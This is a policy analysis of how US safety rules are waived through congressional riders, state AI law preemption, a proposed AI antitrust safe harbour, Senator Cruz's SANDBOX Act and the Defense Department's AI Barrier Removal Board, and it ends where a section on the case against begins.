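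Lower courts have followed these rulings, sometimes reluctantly. Molloy upheld the wolf clause in 2011 because he thought precedent required it, though he said the clause was an affront to the separation of powers. The Ninth Circuit affirmed his decision. In July 2023 the Fourth Circuit halted work on the Mountain Valley Pipeline despite the new clause. The Supreme Court lifted those orders within weeks, without giving reasons, and the Fourth Circuit then dismissed the cases.

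Even through a rider, Congress cannot reopen a lawsuit for money that the courts have finally decided, or violate constitutional rights. An injunction against future conduct gives a project's opponents less security, because it depends on the law staying the same. Congress could therefore free Tellico from an injunction that the Supreme Court had upheld.

### State AI laws and the budget bill

The best-known AI riders concerned *preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law, rather than exemptions for particular projects. Preemption frees a whole industry from state rules, including rules that no state has written yet, without anyone naming a particular project or weighing its benefits. Unless Congress passes a federal standard at the same time, preemption may leave nothing in place of the state rules.

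In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a clause barring states from enforcing most laws that regulate AI for ten years. Because a flat ban was vulnerable under the Byrd rule, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the clause as a condition on federal broadband money, and the Senate parliamentarian advised that the new version could stay. On 1 July the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

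Supporters of preemption have a serious complaint about the number of state rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131. It estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, but that figure depends on the group's own assumptions. Any cost caused by differing state rules is a much stronger reason for a common federal rule than for ten years with no enforceable state rules and no federal ones to replace them.

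*Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (Everett, 2025) reports that the White House and its allies tried again with the defence bill late in 2025. Negotiators dropped the proposal within days, according to Michael Jones's *Inside the AI power play that nearly slipped into the NDAA*. Opponents did not need a roll-call vote this time because the clause never reached the final text. The bill Congress passed dealt with how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI.

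On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order instead. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and barred states with "onerous" ones from some broadband funding. Governors and legislators of both parties objected (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, argued that "an executive order can't block states". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, also argues that neither the President nor an agency can cancel a state law without Congress (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

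Pressure can weaken state AI laws even without a federal statute. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against the original. It is hard to know how much the lawsuits contributed, but defeating a rider clearly does not end the federal campaign against state laws. The lawmakers who wrote the leading House bill on frontier AI are now divided over a rewrite that would let stronger state laws survive.

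### The antitrust exemption

Another AI rider concerned antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making agreements that restrict trade. Two AI companies that agreed to delay their next models could violate it even if they acted out of fear of an accident. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the defence bill earlier in 2026.

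On 13 July Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, submitted such a clause as an amendment to the Senate's defence bill, the first of 108 amendments in that day's *Congressional Record* (2026). The next day the Senate failed to open debate on the defence bill, by 50 votes to 46, after Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to the bill's cost (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). A rider can stall for reasons unrelated to its merits. On 23 July the two senators introduced the proposal as a separate Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It went to the Judiciary Committee, according to wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026). That committee handles antitrust and would not have reviewed the amendment.

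The two texts cover much the same dangers, including weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, theft of models by hostile states, AI that people can no longer control, and AI that improves itself in ways that could lead to any of these. Companies could share information about such risks. They could also coordinate to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI, if they first gave the government written notice of the risk and the planned restriction.

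No official would have to approve the plan, and the bill sets no waiting period. If somebody later sued, the companies would have to prove it was more likely than not that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of what they did served another purpose. Under the separate bill, the Attorney General could also ask a court to stop them, but would have to show that their arrangement was reasonably likely to increase the overall risk. This safeguard is useful because a pause by careful companies might let careless ones catch up.

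The notices would be secret, and officials could not choose to release them under the Freedom of Information Act. Secrecy makes sense for a description of how to steal a model, but it would also cover the scope of an agreement among the largest companies to hold back their products. A smaller rival could still sue over conduct outside the exemption, but only if it learned of that conduct.

Specialists would probably have noticed two further problems. First, the July amendment protected companies that exchange information to coordinate a delay, while the bill ten days later also protected the agreement to delay. Under the amendment, companies might have been free to discuss a pause but not clearly free to carry it out. Second, both texts prohibit price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts only for information sharing, not for coordinated delays. The requirement of an exclusive safety purpose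 would probably exclude a price-fixing scheme anyway, but an agreement to release fewer products can raise prices even if nobody mentions prices.

In *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026), the sponsors focused on Chinese espionage. They described the bill as a narrow safe harbour that excludes anticompetitive conduct, but did not mention that it would let rivals agree to delay development. Supporters ranged from Google and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. They mainly argued that companies already have legal protection for sharing information about ordinary cyberattacks, but no comparable protection for threats specific to AI.

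After Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a narrow antitrust waiver, lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies asked whether it would entrench the market power of the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. The Trump administration dismissed the industry's request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Unlike the other exemptions in this account, an antitrust exemption would let companies take more care, by lifting a rule meant to protect competition. It might make AI safer, but that depends on whether the companies use it for the purpose they put in the notice, and a committee would want to question them about that.

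### What is in the current defence bill

The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July 2026, by 219 votes to 206. Negotiators had not published the final text by 4 December. Eastland, describing what they had agreed to include, mentions the three chip bills but not the antitrust exemption or preemption.

The chip bills would tighten the law. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, the Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already considered and advanced versions of all three, according to an article republished by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026). The leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

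A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded negotiators to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act. Private negotiation can therefore protect regulation as well as block it. In 2025 it helped to defeat preemption, which would have taken away states' power to regulate, and in the same weeks it helped Nvidia avoid a new restriction. The Senate's draft defence bill also had new limits on military AI, including a requirement for human judgment over lethal force (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026)). A general ban on policy riders would block such safeguards as well as exemptions.

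### Elected legislators and unread clauses

The defence of riders is that voters can remove the legislators who pass them. Kranz and Mergen make a version of this argument on the blog Notice & Comment. They note that Congress bypassed the experts when it exempted Tellico and removed protection from wolves, but that it is arguably the most democratically accountable branch and that both decisions followed years of public debate. A Secretary of Defense who exempts an oil programme cannot claim the same accountability or debate. Whether a valley is worth more than a fish is also partly a question of values, which legislators have a better claim to answer than scientists or judges do.

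This argument depends on legislators knowing what they are voting for. In 2025 Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted for the House budget bill, then admitted that she had not known it contained a moratorium on state AI laws and said she would have voted against it if she had. The bill had passed by a single vote. Greene was unusually frank, but there is no reason to think she was the only member who had missed the clause.

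Congress can also change safety laws through a standalone bill. On 3 December 2026 Trump signed a law that speeds up federal permits, alters reviews under the Endangered Species Act and limits who can sue over a project (Neenan 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). Some Democrats considered it a major rollback of environmental protection. It may well weaken more safeguards than any single rider, but members of both parties voted for it knowing that these changes were its subject.

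A separate vote on a rider gives voters some of the same information. When senators voted on the AI moratorium separately, almost none defended it. But a majority may support an exemption even in a public vote. The Senate also held separate votes on Tellico and the Mountain Valley Pipeline, and both projects went ahead.

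## Waivers that let companies test AI products

Congress has to pass a new law each time it exempts something by rider. Senator Ted Cruz, who rewrote the failed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, has proposed a standing procedure instead. His *SANDBOX Act* (2025) would let companies ask for temporary waivers from federal rules that hold back their AI products. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the President on science, would run the programme and could overrule an agency that refused a waiver.

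The bill has made little progress. Cruz introduced it on 10 September 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which he chairs. As of June 2026, the science policy news site FYI listed no later action and no cosponsors on its page for the bill, *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act*. Democrats then won both chambers in November, taking the Senate 56 to 44 by Lau and colleagues' count, so Cruz will lose his chairmanship in January 2027. The bill will lapse at about the same time unless Congress passes it first. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new majorities will press for laws on data centres and the safety of the most advanced AI models, among other subjects.

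The idea of AI sandboxes will probably outlast the bill. The White House included them in the AI framework it put to Congress in March 2026, according to GovCIO Media's *White House AI Framework Prioritizes Innovation, Calls for Fewer Barriers*, and several states and countries have them or are planning them.

### Who can apply, and for which rules

Any company under US jurisdiction could apply if it had a business incorporated or mainly based in the United States, or would set one up within 180 days of signing an agreement. It would have to disclose any criminal convictions of its directors and senior managers, name each rule it wanted waived, and explain why.

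Under Cruz's bill, a company applying for a waiver would also have to describe the reasonably foreseeable risks of waiving each rule, explain how it would reduce them, and argue that the benefits outweigh them. The bill names three kinds of risk: danger to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive trade practices. It defines economic damage as "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets. A company whose AI gave ruinous investment advice could argue that its customers' losses are not economic damage, because nothing was physically harmed.

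The list of benefits is more generous. A product can count as beneficial if it helps consumers, creates jobs, advances AI or just makes the applicant's own business more efficient. The applicant does not have to show that its product would be as safe as one that follows the rule, although states seeking waivers under the Affordable Care Act must meet a similar test.

The waivers could cover almost any federal regulation or guidance document, including rules that Congress specifically ordered an agency to write, but not statutes. The programme also could not set aside state laws or consumers' rights to sue, according to *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026).

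Waiving a regulation leaves more protection in place when Congress wrote the duty into the statute itself. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that lenders' duty to explain why they refused someone credit makes it hard to use AI models that nobody fully understands. That duty is in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a waiver of the regulation would leave most of it in force. But Congress left vehicle safety standards to the Department of Transportation, and when a standard is waived, little remains in the statute to enforce. An AI safety law that left the detailed rules to an agency would have the same weakness.

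A waiver could not undo an order aimed at one company, because such an order does not count as a rule under the sandbox bill. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on advanced AI, would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders against a developer whose model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A waiver probably could not lift those orders, but it could lift any general safety standards under the same act.

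The Director of OSTP could also apply to waive any rule himself if he thought this would advance AI in the United States. If he obtained a waiver, he would publish it, and any company could apply to use it. Such a waiver would come closer to suspending a rule for everybody than an ordinary exemption from the Endangered Species Act, which covers one applicant's project.

### One application from start to finish

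Suppose a company wants to run driverless delivery vans, but some federal vehicle rules are written for vehicles with drivers. Kraus reports that the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told OSTP that the assumption of a driver appears throughout transport regulation. Vehicle safety law has its own exemption procedure, but Cruz's bill does not require the company to try that first.

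In the timeline below, the programme is already running and OSTP receives a complete application on 3 January 2028. Each official takes all the time the bill allows, and the Department of Transportation refuses the waiver.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 January 2028 | OSTP receives the application |
| 17 January | OSTP's 14 days to pass it to the department run out |
| 16 April | The department's 90 days end; it has asked for its one 30-day extension |
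| 16 May | The department refuses and files its reasons |
| 30 May | The company appeals to OSTP (the bill sets no deadline for this) |
| 29 July | OSTP's 60 days end; the Director overrules the department |
| 12 September | OSTP's 45 days to supply a written agreement end; all parties sign and the waiver begins |
| 22 October | The company's first report is due |
| 12 October 2029 | Its mid-term report is due |
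| 13 August 2030 | Its final report for the period is due, with notice that it wants a renewal |
| 12 September 2030 | The two-year waiver ends and the first renewal begins |
| 12 September 2038 | The fourth and last renewal ends |

The company waits 253 days for its waiver, almost as long as the 280 days that an exemption from the Endangered Species Act can take, even though the sandbox has no hearing. If the department had never replied, the waiver could have begun by 31 May, after 149 days.

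The department can also tell the company what would make the vans acceptable, perhaps a lower speed or a remote operator, which is more useful than a flat refusal. The company then has 60 days to change its plan, and the department has up to 60 more days to review it. This resembles the search for a reasonable and prudent alternative in wildlife law.

The waiver takes effect only after the company, the Director and the head of the agency have all signed the agreement. Cruz did not specify what happens if an agency head loses the appeal and then declines to sign. An overruled agency might refuse to sign until it gets stricter terms, though the company could sue if OSTP failed to supply an agreement.

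Once the vans are on the road, the company must report any incident that harms the health and safety of "a consumer" to OSTP and the department within 72 hours. The bill does not define "consumer". A customer waiting for a parcel is plainly one, but a cyclist the van knocks down may not be. The company would not have to report a near miss involving either of them.

The Director can revoke the waiver only if the company breaks the written agreement, and must first give the company 30 days to fix the breach. The department has a faster remedy, because the company loses its protection from penalties while it is in breach. A serious accident is not in itself a reason to revoke the waiver, and the company can keep driving after one unless the agreement forbids it. A careful department would therefore insist on a clause that takes the vans off the road after a serious injury.

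Renewal is close to automatic, because the Director "shall grant" it unless the relevant facts have materially changed or the company has broken the agreement and cannot correct the breach. The department has no formal role in the decision. In the example, a new President takes office four months after the waiver begins. In 2030, the new Director would normally have to renew the waiver, even though an earlier Director granted it over the department's objections.

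### When an agency does not reply

If an agency misses its deadline, the Director must presume that it does not object and may proceed with the application. *WTAS*, the Senate Commerce Committee's collection of endorsements, quotes the Abundance Institute, a think tank, praising the bill because it "flips the burden onto regulators".

A rule of this kind makes sense because leaving an application undecided harms the company as much as refusing it, and the agency never has to give reasons that a court could examine. A deadline would not change that unless missing it had a consequence.

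But under the bill, refusing a waiver takes an agency much more work than not responding. An agency that refuses must explain how the waiver could cause harm, how likely the harm is, why it could not approve part of the request, and what information it relied on. The bill puts no limit on the number of applications and gives agencies no money to review them. If an agency receives thirty applications but has the staff to review only ten in the time allowed, OSTP can treat the other twenty as unopposed.

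An agency head who thinks a waiver is dangerous but does not want to quarrel with the White House may also prefer to let the deadline pass, since no approval would then carry his signature. On the Endangered Species Committee, by contrast, a member's absence works against the applicant.

The larger problem is that an agency that doesn't reply also files no record of the risks, and later safeguards depend on that record. The written agreement must contain terms to reduce the risks "described in the record of the agency decision", and the company's public warning to consumers must mention the risks that the record identifies. Without a record, these duties don't cover any risks. The Director could still insist on conditions, since he has to sign the agreement. The company's application would contain its own account of the risks, but he would not have to use it.

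A waiver may also be harder to challenge if it takes effect because an agency said nothing. Cruz listed four actions that courts must treat as final and therefore open to review: an agency's record of its decision, the renewal of a waiver, the revocation of one, and a failure by OSTP to supply an agreement. A waiver that takes effect through an agency's silence is not on the list. Opponents could argue that it is final under the ordinary rules, and they might win, but the company would have a reason to ask the judge to dismiss the case before hearing arguments about the vans.

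### The sponsors' case

Cruz argues in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* that developers need room to test products without "outdated or inflexible federal rules", and that China may otherwise set the terms on which the world uses AI. Meta, Microsoft and the chip designer Arm welcomed his plans.

The point about outdated rules is the more persuasive of the two. A rule written for human drivers may protect nobody in a driverless van, and an agency can take years to rewrite it. Delay also harms people. Cruz has written about AI diagnostic tools that help patients recover from strokes, and patients cannot benefit from such tools while the tools await approval. Kraus cites a 2025 survey in which 44 per cent of US-based developers said that regulation had delayed their AI products. A trade association commissioned the survey,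 so the figure may be too high, and it does not show how many of the delays were justified.

The argument about China is weaker as a case for this bill. As Kraus notes, some measures that would help the United States compete, such as the Chip Security Act, add rules.

Supporters also stress that a company in the sandbox remains accountable, and the text largely supports this. Criminal law still applies except where the waiver expressly covers it. Consumers keep their existing rights to sue for damages or a court order. The company must disclose on a public website that it is in the programme and, if the product is still being tested, that it may not work as intended.

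Those rights may protect people less in practice than they appear to. People injured by a product often rely on the breach of a safety rule as evidence that the maker was careless, and a maker with a waiver has not breached the rule. A lawsuit also comes after the injury, which most safety rules are meant to prevent. The Coalition for Sensible Safeguards (2025), an alliance of more than 220 labour, consumer and environmental groups, objects that the bill relies on a website notice where it should require real protection. This objection slightly undervalues the written agreement, but it is accurate for any waiver whose agreement contains no conditions.

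The James Madison Institute, another supportive think tank, compares the sandbox to clinical trials, which show which medicines work and which are unsafe. The bill does not meet the standard of a good drug trial, which has a comparison group and measures outcomes chosen in advance, and which somebody other than the manufacturer can stop when patients come to harm. Companies would select themselves for the sandbox by applying, and would report on their own products.

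### The critics' case

Nabil (2025), who supports sandboxes, makes perhaps the most telling criticism. *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act*, written for the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, argues that a sandbox exists so that regulators can learn which rules need changing. Cruz's stated purposes, which are the development of AI products, economic opportunity, jobs and innovation, do not include learning about rules.

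Nabil also objects to putting OSTP in charge, because it has no enforcement powers and no specialists in medical devices or road vehicles comparable to those at the agencies it could overrule. He would prefer separate sandboxes, with the Food and Drug Administration, for example, running the one for medical devices.

The bill lets OSTP overrule the expert agency on a loose standard. The Director only has to decide that the appeal "sufficiently addresses the concerns" the agency raised. When he has filed the application himself, he writes the response to the agency's objections and then judges whether it is good enough. He may also have helped a company fill in its application before he rules on its appeal. Manuel Lujan was in a similar position in the Oregon timber case, but he needed four other votes.

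Allowing appeals to somebody outside the agency is still defensible. Regulators take the blame when a product they approved hurts people, but hardly anyone blames them when a useful product arrives late, so they may refuse too often. OSTP seems likely to approve too often, since the bill gives it the task of promoting AI but no responsibility for road deaths or faulty devices. An appeal body with no stake in either outcome would address the sponsors' complaint about cautious agencies just as well.

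Critics also fear favouritism. Goodwin, in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, describes the scheme as deregulation handed out as political favours, with little transparency. Nabil worries that a company with a waiver gains an advantage over rivals who must still obey the rule, and that well-connected companies will get the waivers. He adds that the bill sets no clear criteria for choosing among applicants. The bill does require OSTP to publish, after public comment, the criteria it will use to assess risk, and to give Congress the names of successful applicants every year. But the public could not comment on a particular application, and the bill does not require anyone to publish the agreement. An agency must consult the private sector and technical experts but need not consult the people who would share a road with the vans, as the Coalition also notes.

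Any company can apply to use a waiver that the Director has obtained, which reduces the danger of favouritism. Meta welcomed the bill's broad scope for a similar reason, saying that companies other than "a select few" could benefit. But waiving a rule for every applicant would no longer be a small, supervised test. OSTP would have to choose between favouring a few companies and experimenting on a large part of the public.

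Long waivers make this advantage worse. A waiver could last ten years, with an initial two-year term and four two-year renewals. Nabil gives the maximum as twelve years, but that is the life of the programme. Most sandboxes for financial products limit testing to between six months and two years, according to an estimate he takes from the law professor Hilary Allen. A company that has sold a product for a decade is no longer testing it, and its customers and employees would lobby hard against bringing back the waived rule.

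Other criticisms conflict with the bill's text. The Coalition writes that the bill could arguably reach any law that applies to an AI company, but the bill's waivers exclude statutes. AI Now Institute's *Reject Federal Sandbox and Civil Immunity Bills* describes this bill and another as a moratorium that would stop states from passing and enforcing AI laws. Cruz's bill contains no such ban, and directs OSTP to coordinate with state programmes. The Alliance for the Future, which supports the bill, makes the same mistake when it credits the bill with helping to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The subtitle of Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, published in September 2026, calls the mechanism unprecedented, but the power to waive laws for border barriers is broader, at least formally, because it covers statutes.

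### The yearly list of rules to repeal

Each May the Director would send Congress a "special message" listing the rules that agencies had waived, how often they had waived them, and which ones Congress should amend or repeal. The Director would also list refusals and the reasons for them. Congress could then use a fast procedure to act on some or all of the recommendations. A House or Senate committee that had not finished with the proposal after ten legislative days would lose control of it, and the House would debate it for no more than two hours.

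The bill prevents senators from filibustering the motion to take up a proposal to repeal a rule, but it sets no limit on debate over the proposal itself, so opponents might still be able to demand 60 votes. Kraus reads the procedure as removing the filibuster and letting a simple majority of senators repeal a rule, which may go slightly too far. The same part of the bill refers to the sandbox by a section number that does not exist in the bill. The missing debate limit and the wrong section number look like errors that a committee would have corrected.

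The two main critics object to this procedure for different reasons. The Coalition thinks it would turn temporary waivers into permanent exemptions with too little debate, while Nabil considers an annual message and a vote of Congress too slow and too political. He wants agencies to use what they learn to revise their own rules. His method would also be safer, because an agency that repeals a rule normally has to publish its reasons, answer objections and defend the result in court, whereas Congress can repeal a rule just because a majority dislikes it.

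Some of the bill's supporters seem to want that. Americans for Tax Reform, a lobby group, welcomed the chance to "make a list of every dumb rule standing in the way". The bill lets the Director recommend repealing a rule "for any reason", even if no company has tried working without it.

### The record of earlier sandboxes

AI sandboxes are too new to have much of a track record. Kraus lists Utah, Texas, the United Kingdom, Spain, Brazil and Singapore among the places that have or are preparing one, and the European Union's AI Act requires every member state to create or join at least one. In October 2025, Nabil thought it was still unclear whether the American state programmes would attract companies or lead to better rules.

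Older sandboxes for other industries give some idea of what to expect. Nabil has collected the number of companies each had admitted:

| Sandbox | Companies admitted | By |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, financial technology | More than 200 | Late 2021 |
| United Kingdom, financial technology | More than 100 | Late 2021 |
| Utah, legal services | 31 | Within a year of opening in August 2020 |
| Hawaii, digital currency | 16 | November 2021 |
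| Arizona, financial technology | 11 | November 2021 |
| Several other US states, financial technology | None | Late 2021 |

At least ten American states opened sandboxes for financial technology, but only Arizona's and Hawaii's succeeded. Nabil attributes Utah's better result in legal services to clear eligibility rules, broad participation and regulators who stayed involved. The financial sandboxes probably also did worse because a state can waive only its own rules, so companies still had to obey federal ones. A national programme could waive federal rules, but companies would still have to follow the law of every state they operated in.

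Participation can also collapse for political reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for consumer lending, ended its sandbox in 2022 under President Biden, then announced in early 2025, under President Trump, that it would take applications again. A company deciding whether to build a product around a waiver has to consider who will win the next election. This uncertainty is an argument for Cruz's nearly automatic renewals, though they also protect bad waivers.

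These figures count admissions but not applications, refusals, or customers harmed. A sandbox that admitted every applicant would score higher on this measure than one that turned away dangerous products. A low number of harms would not show that a sandbox works either, because one that admitted no companies would have none.

Even a full count of incidents would provide little evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash for every 100 million miles. If the company in the example ran 100 vans for 50,000 miles a year each, they would cover 10 million miles during its first two-year waiver. If their rate of fatal crashes were five times that of human drivers, they would have 0.5 fatal crashes on average in that time, with about a 61 per cent chance of none. The Director could then report, probably in good faith, that the company had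 operated safely without the rule.

The fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that the vans were no worse than human drivers, which would take 60 years. Minor crashes happen far more often, so a problem would show up in them much sooner, but only if the company had to report all of them and the miles its vans had driven. Cruz's bill requires it to report how many consumers took part and any "adverse incident", but not the miles driven.

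A good result in the sandbox is also weaker evidence for repeal than the yearly message would imply. A company with a waiver has signed an agreement, files reports and knows that OSTP can inspect its records. If Congress repealed the rule, every company could ignore it without being bound by such an agreement.

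## Waivers for governments' own AI systems

A government department that uses AI has often written the rules it must follow, so it can grant its own exceptions, whereas a company under the SANDBOX Act would have to persuade someone else to waive a rule. At the US Department of Defense, or Department of War, a board created in January 2026 can waive many kinds of requirement to get AI into use faster. Under an older procedure, the department's second-ranking official can waive a special review of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action.

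### The Barrier Removal Board

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, two months before he signed the national security finding for the Gulf. He told the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to give the board "authority to waive non-statutory requirements", meaning requirements that Congress has not written into law.

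If the board cannot remove an obstacle, it can escalate the matter to the Deputy Secretary for immediate resolution, according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The Deputy Secretary cannot waive a statute on his own authority either, but he can settle a dispute between offices or use any exception that Congress has provided.

Hegseth wanted officials to eliminate "blockers" in several areas. One was the *authority to operate*, a formal decision that a system is secure enough to run on a military network. Others were testing, certification, contracting, data sharing and hiring. It isn't entirely clear whether he meant the checks themselves or only the things that slow them down, but he ended the list with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he meant the checks too. He also told officials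 to weigh risks against each other as if the country were at war.

The strategy centres on seven priority projects. Three are for combat. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways to use AI in combat, Agent Network develops AI agents that help commanders plan and carry out attacks, and Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Two are for intelligence. Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours, and Project Grant is meant to make deterrence more dynamic. The other two are GenAI.mil, which gives the department's three million personnel access to commercial AI models, and Enterprise Agents, which uses AI agents for office work. Hegseth did not restrict the board to helping these seven projects.

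Unlike the Endangered Species Committee, the board has no set criteria, because Hegseth gave none in his memo. He also did not name its members, limit how long a waiver may last or require anyone to publish it. The under secretary who runs the board, Emil Michael, also receives monthly reports on the progress of the seven projects. He is therefore responsible both for getting them finished and for deciding which requirements they can skip.

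Hegseth set up a second body with a similar task in a separate memo the same day. The group, under Michael, was to give technical direction and clear "bureaucratic blockers" to new technology, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*.

### Safeguards in law and safeguards in policy

The limit on the board's power protects only safeguards that Congress has put into law, which bind the department unless Congress changes them or has written in an exception. Many of the detailed rules on military AI are policies that the department adopted itself, in directives, manuals or instructions, and its leaders can waive them whenever they choose.

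One of these rules, in the department's manual for testing AI, requires the government to test a model on data independent of the contractor's training data, according to Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026). A model that has already learned from the test data can score well and then fail on new data. Another rule took effect in September 2026. It requires a person to review and approve any AI-assisted change to software that affects security or safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The board could apparently waive either rule for a project that was running late.

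| Safeguard | Where it is written | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Independent data for testing AI models | Department manual | Apparently the board |
| Human review of AI-written changes to safety-critical software | Department instruction | Apparently the board |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Department directive | The Deputy Secretary, and possibly the board |
| Assessment of major AI systems by January 2028 | Defence authorisation act for 2026 | Congress |
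| Notice to Congress when the department waives the review of autonomous weapons | Defence authorisation act for 2026 | Congress |

The act in the last two rows became law three weeks before Hegseth's memo. It orders the department to create a team that will write a standard way of assessing AI models. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the team has until June 2027 to finish, and the department must assess its major AI systems by January 2028. The board cannot cancel those assessments.

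But the department, rather than Congress, will set the standards of performance that a system must meet, so they will be policy, and the board may be able to waive them for a particular system. A system also counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and the definition leaves out systems used solely for research or testing. As Basumallik and colleagues point out, some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users.

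Some rules are hard to place in either group. Congress told the department to develop security standards for AI and apply them to contractors, by amending its procurement regulations or by a similar method. Such regulations can have the force of law even though Congress did not write them. Hegseth did not say whether the board may waive them. If it can, the department could adopt a safeguard that Congress ordered and then exempt individual projects from it.

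The department can also avoid the need for a waiver by rewriting a policy for everyone. In January Hegseth redefined "responsible AI" as truthful systems that the department uses securely and within the law, and he ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memo. Under the department's more demanding 2022 strategy, neither a single ethical review before purchase nor a final check before use was enough to make a system responsible.

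Outsiders may not find out when a policy changes. In April 2026 the military revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change, according to a Bloomberg investigation republished by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new text describes possible future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor it, but does not authorise such a system. Officials replied that a human is always involved in critical decisions. The public learned of the revision from journalists more than a month later, whereas Congress would have had to amend a statute openly.

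### The case for speed

Hegseth argued that military AI is a race and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", or of using models that do not fully do what people intend. Michael added that the department had historically failed to use AI to its full potential, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

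The complaint about delay is well founded. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, but the armed services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software for their networks. Some of that time is spent repeating work. Courtney, a naval officer, gives the example of an Air Force AI system that predicts when aircraft engines need maintenance. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, its testers would start again and would not even have to read the Air Force's results.

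Other repeat assessments are more useful. After the Army authorises a system for its main network, it has to assess the system again before soldiers can use it on devices in the field. Those devices may have no network connection, so the system may behave differently on them and a second assessment could find new faults. To save time without adding risk, a board has to distinguish these assessments from less useful ones.

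A waiver board would normally decide for each system whether delay or a fault is the greater danger. Hegseth settled that question in advance by declaring that delay is the greater danger. His general claim gives the board little help in judging a particular system, because the harm depends on what the system does. An outdated or faulty model for drafting letters would harm the military much less than one for detecting missiles.

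The board's schedule also fits the 30-day target badly. If it meets once a month, a request that arrives just after a meeting may wait for almost the whole period. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) recount in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that in May 2026 the department increased the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each company released a new model every three months, the department would have 32 to approve in a year, or nearly three for every meeting. The board would probably start issuing waivers that cover whole classes of models, and would then know less about each model.

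Courtney argues that a standing rule would save more time than the board, which deals with obstacles one by one after they arise and does not create a way for one service to accept another's approval.

Hegseth later issued such a rule for counter-drone weapons. Under a memo he signed on 28 September 2026, a military service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. If the responsible office has not answered within 30 days, the applicant must alert the Secretary's office. Under the SANDBOX Act, by contrast, an agency that did not respond would be treated as having no objection.

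This approach keeps the first review and removes the second, so the weapon still gets an independent check. However, an error in the first review will spread to every service that relies on it. Anyone can still see which check was removed and the conditions for restoring it, which is not possible with an unpublished waiver.

### The case against

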